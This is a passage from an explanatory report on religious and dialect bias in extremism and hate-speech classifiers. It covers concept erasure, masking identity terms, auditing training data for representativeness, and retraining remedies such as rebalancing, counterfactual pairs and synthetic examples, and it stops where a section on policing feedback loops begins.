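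These results don't prove that the models used race in their decisions. A vector can contain information that the final decision ignores, and an attacker that is right 56% of the time reveals little about any one author. The race labels are also estimates, inferred from where people tweeted and which words they used, so the experiment mostly measured whether information about dialect remained in the vectors. Elazar and Goldberg consider this an extreme case because language predicts the label so well. But attackers also consistently classified some tweets that were not in any obvious dialect, such as "I want to be tan again".

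Xia, Field and Tsvetkov used adversarial training to make a hate speech classifier less sensitive to African American English. Han reports that this method removed information about dialect on some datasets, especially early in training, but that beyond a certain point the classifier also became worse at detecting hate speech.

### Concept erasure

Later methods, known as concept erasure, replace the contest between two networks with a direct calculation. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict a trait from the vectors, removed the direction in the vectors that it had used, and repeated this until linear classifiers could find nothing more. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues did it in one step. Their formula makes the smallest change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance, that gives every group the same average vector:

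E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z

Here X is the changed vector and Z is the author's group. When this condition holds, a logistic regression trained on the changed vectors provably can't predict the group any better than a guess that ignores the post. Adversarial training doesn't offer this guarantee.

The guarantee covers only linear methods. Suppose two numbers in the vector are usually both high or both low for Muslim authors, while for other authors one is usually high and the other low. Each number has the same average in both groups, so logistic regression cannot distinguish the groups, but a neural network that combines the two numbers can. Neural network layers that process the vector after erasure may therefore recover what the formula appeared to remove.

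The guarantee also depends on the data used to fit the formula, so a developer who fits it to English tweets has no assurance that the guarantee holds for Arabic posts on Telegram. Fitting the formula also requires examples labelled with each author's religion, which platforms seldom have.

Erasure can also remove a classifier's ability to detect extremism. If every extremist example came from a Muslim author and every harmless one from a non-Muslim, religion and the label would be the same variable. Giving the two religious groups the same average vector would then give extremist and harmless posts the same average, and a logistic regression could not learn to separate them. Erasure therefore can't compensate for a training set that lacks harmless posts by Muslims.

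### What blinding hides

Masking can hide whom a threat targets. A call to gather outside an embassy at eleven on Saturday is probably a protest, while the same call for a synagogue may be intimidation. If a developer masks both places, the classifier receives two identical posts. A marker such as "religious building" would preserve some of the difference but would not show which community needed protection, so a platform could not use it to check whether it missed more threats against Jews than against Muslims.

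Identity terms can also be evidence about the author. Hemphill found that the plural nouns "Jews" and "Blacks" helped distinguish white supremacists from other users, and masking them would remove this signal. Masking might also remove much of the evidence in jihadist propaganda. Fernandez and Alani describe a study of 1.9 million tweets by Islamic State supporters, in which Badawy and Ferrara found that theological and sectarian content played a crucial role alongside violent content.

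Deleting protected variables from the records as well as the model's inputs also prevents anyone from measuring discrimination. Patternizr's models never received suspects' race, but its designers could test for racial disparity because the NYPD kept race in its crime reports. Elazar and Goldberg likewise needed race labels to discover that adversarial training had failed.

A platform that doesn't know its users' religion is like a police force that has deleted the protected variable from its data. Its classifier never receives anyone's religion, but the platform can't measure whether the classifier wrongly flags Muslims more often than non-Muslims. An auditor who is told that a system is "blind" should therefore ask whether the developer withheld the trait only from the model or from everyone. Where the law allows it, a separate team can hold the sensitive data and use them only for testing.

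### The case for masking some words

Masking is still useful against errors caused by single words. In the English template test by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the models rated "I am Muslim" 72% likely to be offensive on average, and "I am Buddhist" 11%. If a developer replaced both words with the same marker, the sentences would be identical and receive the same score. The developer would still need to check that score, because a classifier that gave 72% for every religion would treat them equally but be less accurate.

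With the invented weights used earlier, a naive Bayes classifier gave the harmless tweet advising people to pray and read the Qur'an a 96% probability of being extremist. Masking "Allah" divides the odds by 60 and lowers the probability to about 29%, and masking "Qur'an" as well lowers it to about 1%. The weight of "pray" would stay the same if the naive Bayes classifier were retrained. A logistic regression or a neural network might shift some of the lost weight to "pray", by an amount that would have to be measured in a new test.

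A developer could mask general religious vocabulary but keep terms that refer to an armed group, such as "Islamic State". The software would have to recognise whole phrases, because a list that masks "Islamic" wherever it appears would remove part of that name. It would also have to distinguish Al-Aqsa Mosque from the organisations with "Al-Aqsa" in their names, a distinction Facebook's own staff apparently failed to make in 2021.

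Auditors can also use masking as a simple test. They score each harmless post with and without its religious terms and look for large differences, which show where the classifier depends on those terms. A small difference doesn't rule out bias, because the remaining words may be proxies, as Hartmann and colleagues suspected in Google's service. If the classifier is a language model that works from written instructions, auditors should mask the text itself, because an instruction to ignore religion leaves every clue in the model's input.

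A platform could use both versions in its decisions. If a post scores high only when the religious terms are visible, the platform could send it to a reviewer who knows the language instead of removing it automatically. The reviewer would see the full text, including whom a threat targets. This would prevent some automatic removals, but Griffard's objection also applies, since a reviewer who knows that the software flagged the post may give too much weight to the religious words.

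Developers can also leave identity terms in the data and change what the model learns from them. They can add harmless examples containing those terms, as Dixon and colleagues did for toxicity classifiers, or penalise reliance on the terms during training. Chohlas-Wood and Levine faced a similar problem with distance when they designed Patternizr. Most random pairs of unrelated crimes are far apart, so a model trained on them could have learned to link crimes just because they were close together. They kept distance in the data but added many unrelated crimes that had happened near each other, and adjusted the mixture until the other features mattered about as much as distance and time. For an extremism classifier, the equivalent would be adding harmless posts about prayer, Eid and the Qur'an.

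## Auditing a dataset for representativeness

Developers have to find out which kinds of harmless posts a training set lacks before they can add them. A data audit is a documented check of where a dataset came from, whom it covers, how people labelled it and what it leaves out. It tests representativeness, or how closely the dataset matches the posts the classifier will score. The auditor decides what the data should represent, records its sources, counts the examples of each kind, has people relabel a sample, and compares the dataset with a random sample of live posts.

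### What the data should represent

A dataset can represent a platform's users, its stream of posts or all extremist content. The choice matters because some people post far more than others. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech, draws on all the tweets from 21 September 2022, about 375 million by 40 million users. A random sample of those tweets would give the most weight to the heaviest users, while a random sample of users would count everyone equally.

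An extremism classifier's dataset should usually be compared with the stream of posts that reaches the classifier. If hash matching removes known videos first, those videos don't belong in the comparison.

All extremist content would be a poor standard for judging whether a dataset is representative, because nobody can list all of it. Riabi and colleagues, for example, could search only public groups and channels on Facebook and Telegram when they built their dataset of radical posts in English, French and Arabic. An auditor can check whether the extremist examples cover every ideology and language that the platform's rules apply to, but not whether each appears in its true proportion.

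A training set doesn't need to contain extremist posts in their true proportion, because a random sample would include too few to learn from. The auditor therefore judges representativeness within each label, and mainly checks whether the negative examples resemble the platform's harmless posts. But the precision measured on a test set will not hold on the platform unless that set is a random sample of the platform's posts.

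### Recording where the data came from

For each batch of posts, the auditor records the keywords, seed accounts, dates, platforms and languages, any of which can introduce the collection biases that Fernandez and Alani identified. The record should also cover removals. A dataset collected months after the posts appeared will lack both the extremist posts that the platform caught and the harmless posts that it wrongly removed, so an audit of the surviving posts can overlook an earlier classifier's mistakes.

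In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for this record. They wanted every dataset to have a datasheet, just as every electronic component has one describing its test results and recommended uses. The datasheet would explain why people created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. For data about people, the form includes a question about whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by race, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

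A data statement, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, is a similar record for language data that focuses on who wrote the text, who labelled it and which varieties of language it contains. Riabi and colleagues published one for their dataset. The posts date from July 2015 to April 2023, but collection began in July 2022, so the oldest posts had survived about seven years of moderation and may be milder than those that platforms removed. The Arabic posts mix Modern Standard Arabic with dialects, but the statement gives no figures for each, so an auditor concerned about Palestinian Arabic would have to count those posts.

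*HatePRISM* (2025) contains a checklist for hate-speech datasets that covers the annotators' religion and race, and whether they represent the groups the speech targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register a training dataset only if it has a datasheet.

A complete datasheet does not make a dataset representative. A developer could truthfully report that all the negative examples are random English tweets. Anyone who read this would know what was missing, but the classifier would be just as biased.

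### Looking for empty cells

The auditor next counts the examples under each label by ideology, language, dialect and religious vocabulary. The invented dataset below shows why the total for each label isn't enough.

| Posts | Extremist | Not extremist |
|---|---|---|
| English, with religious vocabulary | 2,400 | 60 |
| English, without it | 1,600 | 7,900 |
| Arabic, with religious vocabulary | 1,900 | 0 |
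| Arabic, without it | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 6,000 | 8,000 |

Of the 2,040 Arabic posts, 2,000 are extremist, so a classifier could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of extremism, even though the dataset's totals look reasonably balanced. The dataset also has no harmless devotional posts in Arabic for the classifier to learn from.

Even a cell with posts in it may be unrepresentative. The 60 harmless English posts might all come from one news agency, so the auditor should count accounts as well as posts. The count also depends on the list of religious words, which can easily miss variant spellings or Arabic written in Latin letters. Reading a few hundred posts that contain none of the listed words gives a rough idea of how many the list missed.

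### Relabelling a sample

Counting posts doesn't show whether their labels are right, so the auditor draws a random sample from each cell, hides the original labels and asks new people to label the posts. A sample of 500 extremist examples is enough to estimate a mislabelling rate of 10% to within about 2.6 percentage points.

Some of these people should be experts in extremism, who are more likely to recognise coded language. But this expertise isn't always enough. Nikolaev and Mattheis report that Mattheis could not classify four of the 30 documents she read for the study of pretraining data, because they concerned local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. The auditor also needs people from the communities that the classifier may wrongly flag, and from those that extremists attack.

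The new annotators need enough context to judge a post's purpose. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse, such as hate speech and cyberbullying. Only 20 mentioned intent in connection with labelling, and only 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation. The review proposes a set of questions that combines a datasheet with the annotators' instructions, for developers to answer before labelling starts.

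Wang, Koneru and colleagues warn that giving annotators more context can threaten users' privacy, tire annotators and reduce agreement, because people interpret the same background differently. Lower agreement isn't necessarily worse, since annotators who see only the post may agree on the wrong answer.

The choice of annotators also matters in small studies. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) uses 839 quotes, which three raters labelled centrist, extremist or terrorist without discussing them or knowing who had said them. This is good practice, but all three raters belonged to the same team, so they may have shared assumptions that comparing their ratings would not reveal.

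### Comparing the dataset with live posts

Tonneau and colleagues show how to make this comparison for hate speech rather than extremism. They drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages, including Arabic, and another 20,000 for each of four countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, after practising until their agreement reached a set standard. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

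The researchers then tested publicly available models on these random tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck's template sentences. Average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all thresholds, was 87.2% on the templates, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the tweets. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap is a reason for caution about any accuracy figure from a specially collected dataset.

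Some of the gap is due to base rates. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 87% if 30% of posts are hateful, but only 10% if 0.7% are.

The contents of the datasets seem to matter too. Models did better in languages and countries where academic datasets covered the same targets of hatred as real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples. Twelve languages and countries are too few to prove a cause, but the result suggests collecting more of the same kind of post may not help much. Academic datasets generally contained too little political hatred and too much religious hatred.

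For an extremism classifier, the most useful comparison takes less work because it needs few extremism labels. Almost all random posts are harmless, so the auditor can compare them directly with the negative examples. In the invented dataset, about 0.75% of the harmless English posts contain religious vocabulary. If the figure for live posts is 4%, the developer needs about 270 more harmless English posts with religious vocabulary to match it.

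Even if the dataset matched the live posts, a classifier trained on it would still associate religious words with extremism. These words appear in 60% of the English extremist examples, so their combined log-likelihood weight would only fall from about 4.4 to 2.7.

The timing of the sample also matters. The tweets in *HateDay* all come from one Wednesday outside Ramadan. Such a sample probably contains few posts about Friday prayers and almost none about breaking the fast, so an auditor interested in religious language should sample throughout the year.

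### How many posts an audit needs

To estimate a false positive rate for one group, the auditor needs a random sample of that group's harmless posts. The required number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected false positive rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the expected rate is 2% and the margin is half a percentage point, then:

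n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,012

The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 harmless posts per group. Auditing four religious groups in three languages would take about 36,000 posts. Comparing two groups takes more posts, because both estimates are uncertain. With 3,012 posts in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their rates is about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 6,000 posts per group.

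Small groups are difficult to sample. If harmless devotional posts in Arabic make up 0.5% of the stream, an auditor would have to draw about 600,000 random posts to find 3,000 of them. Searching for religious phrases is much quicker, but the result applies only to posts that contain those phrases.

The formula also assumes the posts are independent. Suppose the 3,000 posts come from 100 accounts, with 30 posts each, and the classifier's errors on posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then gives the same precision as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770, independent posts, and the margin of error roughly doubles to one percentage point. Datasets that draw thousands of posts from a few dozen accounts have this problem.

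Missed extremist posts are even harder to measure. At a base rate of 0.1%, 20,000 random posts contain about 20 extremist ones. If the classifier misses two of them, the estimated false negative rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Hate-speech researchers have the same difficulty. The random sample in *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, contained only 49 hateful posts, and the samples Tonneau and colleagues used contained between 31 and 430.

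Auditors usually have to measure false negatives on extremist posts that someone searched for, so the result depends on how they searched. Even these collections can be tiny, and only 28 of the 839 quotes in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* have the terrorist label. If a developer held back a fifth of those 28 for testing, there would be only five or six with which to measure how many the classifier missed.

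### Victim surveys and labelled samples

Auditors of predictive policing can check police records against victim surveys. These surveys ask a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered, including crimes they never reported. They don't cover murder, are a poor guide to drug offences, and are usually too small to give reliable rates for individual neighbourhoods, but their results don't depend on where officers patrol.

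Content moderation has nothing quite like this. Users can report what they have seen, but not how common it is among all posts. Tonneau and colleagues cite a UNESCO survey in which two thirds of social media users said they often encounter hate speech, but fewer than 1% of the tweets in the researchers' own samples were hateful. Both figures can be right, because someone who reads 200 random tweets a day would see one or two hateful ones, and recommendation algorithms may show people more.

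The best available benchmark is therefore a random sample of posts that people have labelled. It avoids the bias of keyword searches but can still reflect the annotators' biases. In *HateDay*, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, which is reassuring but partly reflects how many tweets are obviously harmless. Tonneau and colleagues found that the annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the hateful tweets the models missed, so the benchmark is least certain for the posts where the classifier most needs checking.

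### Published audits

Fernandez and Alani called for carefully labelled datasets that others could reuse, and quoted Parekh and colleagues' warning that "nobody knows how many irrelevant accounts are present in past studies". More recently, de Kock and colleagues noted that datasets of radical content still cover few ideologies and languages.

Published audits of extremism datasets appear rare. Riabi and colleagues come closest to following the full procedure, although they were checking their own dataset.

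| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Decide what the data should represent | Aimed for a representative, multilingual set covering jihadism and the far right |
| Record where the data came from | Published a data statement, but had little information about the contractor's labelling |
| Count the examples | Reported language, platform, ideology and label, but not religious vocabulary |
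| Relabel a sample | Had two linguists relabel almost all the French posts and about a third of the English ones, but none of the Arabic |
| Compare with live posts | Did not do this |

The omissions matter most for Arabic, where there is also no count of harmless religious posts. An auditor could do much of this work on the existing dataset, because the researchers share it on request.

Nikolaev and Mattheis examined somebody else's data, starting from a random sample. They did not look for religious bias, but they did check whether a document's source could help identify extremist text. The extremist and hateful documents they verified all came from different websites, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample. A list of suspicious websites would therefore have missed much of the material, so an auditor can't rely on sources alone.

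### Secrecy, privacy and deleted posts

Outsiders usually can't see a platform's training data. A small platform that buys a classifier may not see the classifier's training data either, as Macdonald and colleagues point out, even though the platform will be responsible for the results. EU law gives auditors and approved researchers some access to the largest platforms. Elsewhere, an auditor can at least ask the developer for a table of counts, which reveals no individual posts. A developer who can't say how many harmless Arabic posts the training set contains probably hasn't checked whether the set is representative.

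Privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also makes researchers reluctant to share posts. Riabi and colleagues replaced identifying details in posts while keeping well-known people and events. Models trained on the altered posts scored about the same overall as models trained on the originals (65.5 against 64.6 in English, and 64.7 against 65.7 in French). An overall score can't show whether the replacements affected how the model treats Muslim names, so the auditor would have to test that separately.

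Some researchers share only the ID numbers of posts so that others can download the posts again. This works badly for extremism because platforms remove the most extreme posts. Twitter's rules also required researchers to make reasonable efforts to delete their copies when a post disappeared. If a dataset starts with 5,000 posts under each label and loses 60% of the extremist posts and 5% of the harmless ones within a year, a second auditor would find 2,000 extremist posts and 4,750 harmless ones. The surviving extremist posts would probably be the mildest, so the audit could contradict the original study even if both were done well.

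Relabelling can also harm the people who do it. Riabi and colleagues reported that the work affected the well-being of their two linguists, even though both had access to psychological support. Their institution began assessing the harm with interviews and surveys about as detailed as those used for post-traumatic stress disorder. People from a community that extremists attack may find the work even harder, because the posts are about them. Auditors can reduce the harm by keeping samples no larger than necessary, letting people stop at any time, and blurring violent images that annotators don't need to see clearly.

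### When a representative sample has biased labels

A dataset can match the stream of posts perfectly and still have biased labels. Suppose annotators wrongly label 5% of harmless posts in Palestinian Arabic as extremist, compared with 1% of harmless posts in other dialects. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly will have a measured false positive rate of zero for both groups, although its real rates will be 5% and 1%. A larger random sample labeled by the same annotators would make the auditor more confident in the measured rates without correcting the error.

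Having other people relabel the posts can expose this bias, but it can't settle every dispute about what extremism means. A measure has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. A label may record only that a moderator would have removed the post under one company's rules in one year. If so, the audit can show how well the dataset represents those decisions, but not how well it represents extremism.

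The choice of definition can considerably change which documents a model classifies as extremist. In the study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, the model Gemma 4 classified 301 documents as extremist under J. M. Berger's definition, which centres on hostility towards an out-group. It classified 205 as extremist under Alex Schmid's definition, which lists typical traits of extremist movements, and 195 under a UK government definition that focuses on threats to rights and democracy. Mattheis read ten documents for each definition and considered five extremist in the UK group, three in Schmid's and two in Berger's. These samples are too small to show which definition works best.

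When a platform changes its rules, labels from before and after the change measure different things. The auditor can have people relabel the same sample under the old and new rules, or under two competing definitions, and report the error rates for each. If the false positive rate for Arabic posts is 1% under one definition and 4% under another, the platform has to justify its choice of definition, because collecting more posts won't resolve the difference.

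## Correcting the training data and retraining

If an audit finds that a training set contains almost no harmless posts about prayer, the developer can collect some and retrain the classifier. Developers can also swap the identity terms in existing posts, penalise the model for relying on those terms, generate artificial posts, or correct the labels. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on toxic or hateful language, not on extremism. A fair test has to count the extremist posts the classifier misses as well as the harmless posts it flags, because a word that misleads the classifier in one post may be real evidence of extremism in another.

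### Adding harmless examples

Police can't easily fill the gaps in their records, because nobody can go back and record crimes that officers never learned about. Developers of extremism classifiers can fill gaps in their training data more easily, because almost all posts are harmless and they can collect more of them.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tried this on a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw. Their training set contained 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared. The table shows some of them.

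| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% |

About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so "gay" must have appeared in only about 0.2% of the harmless ones.

For the terms with the worst imbalance, the researchers added harmless text until comments containing the term were toxic no more often than comments in general. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. The 4,620 additions came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 of the additions and found that 99.5% were harmless. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen additions, to see whether any extra text would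 have helped.

The targeted additions increased the training data by less than 4%. On 77,000 template sentences, they reduced the measured bias in false flags, meaning the variation in false positive rates between terms, by 29%. They also reduced the variation in false negative rates by 16%, so misses were spread more evenly across terms, though there were not necessarily fewer of them. The random additions reduced neither variation. On ordinary comments, the targeted additions barely changed overall accuracy. The chance that the model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one went from 96.0% to 95.9%.

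An extremism classifier would need real posts in its training data, because an encyclopaedia article about Ramadan is a poor substitute for a post about breaking the fast with friends. It would also need posts that argue against extremists, which can look much like extremist posts, as Dong and colleagues point out.

### How rebalancing changes a word's weight

In the earlier naive Bayes example, "Allah" had a weight of about 4.1 because it appeared in 60% of the extremist examples and 1% of the negative ones. Suppose that half the negative examples now come from religious users, and that half of those contain the word. The remaining negative examples still contain it 1% of the time, so its share of all negative examples is:

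0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

The new weight is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.255), or about 0.9, so the word multiplies the odds of extremism by about 2.4 instead of 60. The estimated probability that the harmless tweet about praying and reading the Qur'an is extremist drops from 96% to about 49%. It would probably drop further, because religious users also write "pray" and "Qur'an", so the weights of those words would fall too.

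Extremist posts that contain "Allah" also get lower scores. Suppose a recruitment post contains the word and a slogan that is 500 times as common in the extremist examples as in the negative ones. The classifier gives the post a 97% probability of being extremist with the old weight for "Allah" and 54% with the new one, even if no religious user ever writes the slogan. A platform that removes posts above 90% would no longer remove it.

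The platform could lower its threshold, since harmless religious posts now score lower as well. But it should choose the new threshold using a random sample of live posts, because the rebalanced training set contains a much larger share of religious users than the platform does.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a post that differ only in the identity term. Template tests use such pairs to measure bias, but developers can also train on them. The simplest method is to add a copy of each post with the term swapped and the label unchanged. Another is to penalise the model during training when it scores the two versions differently:

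total loss = classification loss + λ × average difference in score within pairs

Training tries to make the total loss as small as possible, and a larger λ makes equal scores more important.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on a toxicity classifier. Before either was applied, the model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Swapping identity terms in short harmless comments changed the predicted probability by 14 percentage points on average. Adding swapped copies to the training data reduced this only to 12.7 points, while the strongest penalty reduced it to 0.2. For identity terms left out of training, the strongest penalty reduced the average change only from 9.1 points to 7.6. A developer who trained on "Muslim" and "Christian" could therefore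 not assume that the benefit would extend to "Sikh".

The strongest penalty also made the model miss more toxic comments. Among those with identity terms, it missed 83 that the original model had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term could change the correct label in 27 of the 83.

Swapping one identity term for another can change which label is correct. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes the insult. Garg and colleagues also give the example of "black power", which can be harmless where "white power" is not. An extremism classifier would face many such cases. If a developer replaces "Islamic" with "Christian" in a post praising Islamic State, the copy keeps the extremist label even though it praises no known terrorist group. Other swaps change too much, such as replacing "alhamdulillah" with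 "thank God", which changes the language as well as the apparent religion.

Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where swaps are less likely to change the label. The model still learned to treat the terms as almost interchangeable in toxic comments.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, filtered the swaps instead. In a hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "women" does not. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each version of a sentence is, and keeps a swap only if the new version is at least as likely as the original.

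In a test on hate speech from Stormfront, the classifier's F1 score rose from 78.5% to 82.0%. On harmless news sentences, the variation in false positive rates between groups fell by more than four fifths. The share of hateful posts the model caught still varied about as much between groups as before, so the method mainly helped with false flags.

The filter is unreliable, since human judges choosing between two swaps agreed with it only 63% of the time. It also depends on the language model's stereotypes. If the model gives a news report about terrorism a higher probability with "Muslim" than with "Buddhist", the filter discards the swap, and the classifier can keep its bias in the kind of sentence where it may do the most harm.

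More recently, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies on BERT, a language model they used to detect hate speech in public comments. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, they report that none worked consistently. They measured bias by adding up how far each group's error rate was from the average. For Christians, Muslims and Jews, the balancing method of Dixon and colleagues reduced this total from 5.8 percentage points to 3.1 for false positives, but increased it from 30.9 to 33.1 for false negatives.

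Adding swapped copies reduced the false negative figure for religion to 24.1. But it widened the gap between Black and white people from 0.5 to 5.9 points for false positives and from 10.0 to 18.5 points for false negatives. A developer who tested only for religious bias would have missed these wider racial gaps and considered the change an improvement.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

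Developers can also limit how much an identity term contributes to the score, without swapping it for anything. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added this penalty to the training of a BERT classifier:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

φ(w) is the importance of the identity term w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method measures importance by comparing the model's score with and without the term while varying the words around it. This isolates what the term contributes by itself, so the penalty still lets the model use the term in combination with its context. For example, "Jews" should add little to the score by itself but can still add a lot in a sentence about a conspiracy.

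The researchers trained on sentences from Stormfront and, separately, on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, both labelled by annotators for hate speech, not extremism. To measure false flags, they used *New York Times* articles that contained the identity terms and were presumably harmless. The table shows averages over ten training runs. "Penalty" refers to the stronger of two settings.

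| Training data and method | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront, ordinary training | 7.7% | 46% |
| Stormfront, terms deleted | 7.5% | 43% |
| Stormfront, penalty | 4.6% | 46% |
| Gab, ordinary training | 22.2% | 33% |
| Gab, terms deleted | 10.2% | 40% |
| Gab, penalty | 9.9% | 31% |

On Gab, deleting the terms reduced false flags about as much as the penalty did, but made the classifier miss more hateful posts. On Stormfront, deletion hardly changed the false flags, while the penalty reduced them by about 40% without increasing misses. Results varied considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

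News articles are an easier test than posts. With the penalty, the share of correct flags on Gab posts fell from 70% to 64%, so the classifier wrongly flagged more posts even as it improved on news articles. Kennedy and colleagues also penalised only listed terms, 25 for Gab and ten for Stormfront. They chose these from the words a simple classifier relied on most, and a developer could find terms such as "umma" in the same way.

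Wang and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that this kind of training can reduce bias. However, they found that importance scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so developers still have to compare error rates.

### Synthetic examples

Some posts missing from the training data are hard to collect, such as harmless religious posts in a minority dialect, or extremist posts of almost any kind. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that generative AI could supply them, for example by producing text in the style of an under-represented minority. Generated examples seem to help mainly when real ones are scarce, according to Cegin and colleagues (2025), cited in *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026).

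Real examples of extremism are scarce. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for which only 24 were available, so 100 synthetic examples built around extremist keywords were added. Such examples may help a classifier catch more posts containing those keywords, but they also strengthen the association between the keywords and extremism. Without harmless examples containing the same words, the classifier may flag more news reports and condemnations of extremism.

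The largest recent effort, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns hate speech. It had eight language models write texts about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 characters, and selected 67,000 of these texts for training. This training raised the average F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B across four existing test sets from 70.7% to 78.4%. Training on all the groups together also helped the groups with the worst results more than training on each separately. A developer who finds a problem with posts about Muslims may therefore do better to add examples about many groups rather than about Muslims alone.

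F1 combines misses and false flags into one score, so the gain could have come from fewer of either or both. The texts are about the 34 groups, but an extremism classifier also needs to be trained on harmless posts written by religious people.

Generated text can also have the wrong label. *PromptAug* (2025) reports that synthetic examples improved a classifier of online conflict, but that some did not fit their assigned category, partly because of ambiguous humour. In an extremism dataset, harmless text labelled extremist would cause more false flags, and extremist text labelled harmless would cause more misses.

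Stereotypes are harder to find because each example may look reasonable by itself. The posts generated for Riabi and colleagues, for instance, contained stereotyped keywords. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), generated tweets improved hate speech detection but introduced words linked to hate that were absent from the original data, including "terrorizing" and "barbarians". New words can help a classifier recognise unfamiliar hate speech, but they reflect the generator's associations. If a generator is asked for harmless posts by Muslims and mostly writes condemnations of terrorism, the classifier still won't learn to recognise everyday posts such as Eid greetings.

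Repeated training on synthetic data may make this worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained this way became more socially biased before standard quality measures declined much. Developers who use generated posts should therefore compare the classifier's results across groups after every round of training, using only real posts.

### Dialect bias and wrong labels

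Fixing a classifier's response to particular words can leave its response to dialect unchanged. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested several remedies on about 86,000 tweets. One kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, because easy examples often depend on obvious words. A second discouraged the classifier from relying on dialect, and another corrected the labels.

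| Method | Harmless tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Discouraging use of dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest third reduced false flags on tweets that mentioned a minority from 10.2% to 6.3%. Yet the classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets 1.8 times as often as white authors', slightly more than the original ratio of 1.7. The last two columns include both toxic and harmless tweets, so they show bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, as Zhou and colleagues assumed.

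To correct the labels, the researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. F1 fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.6%, which could mean more missed toxic tweets. But the test labels had the same dialect bias, so some of those apparent misses may have been harmless tweets.

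Zhou and colleagues warn against using automatic rewriting in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts in it. For an extremism classifier that makes mistakes on Palestinian Arabic, this would mean asking Palestinian Arabic speakers to check the labels. Their check would include posts marked harmless, to find extremist posts that earlier annotators missed. Developers should do this before creating counterfactual pairs, because a swapped copy of a mislabelled post has the wrong label too.

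## Monitoring bias once the classifier is in use

A developer can correct the training data before release and still have a biased classifier a year later. Platforms retrain their classifiers, often on posts that earlier versions selected for review, so each version's output affects the next one's training data. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback loop most closely in predictive policing.

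### Why patrols return to the same places

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the feedback loop on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records don't show the crimes that officers missed, so Lum and Isaac estimated drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

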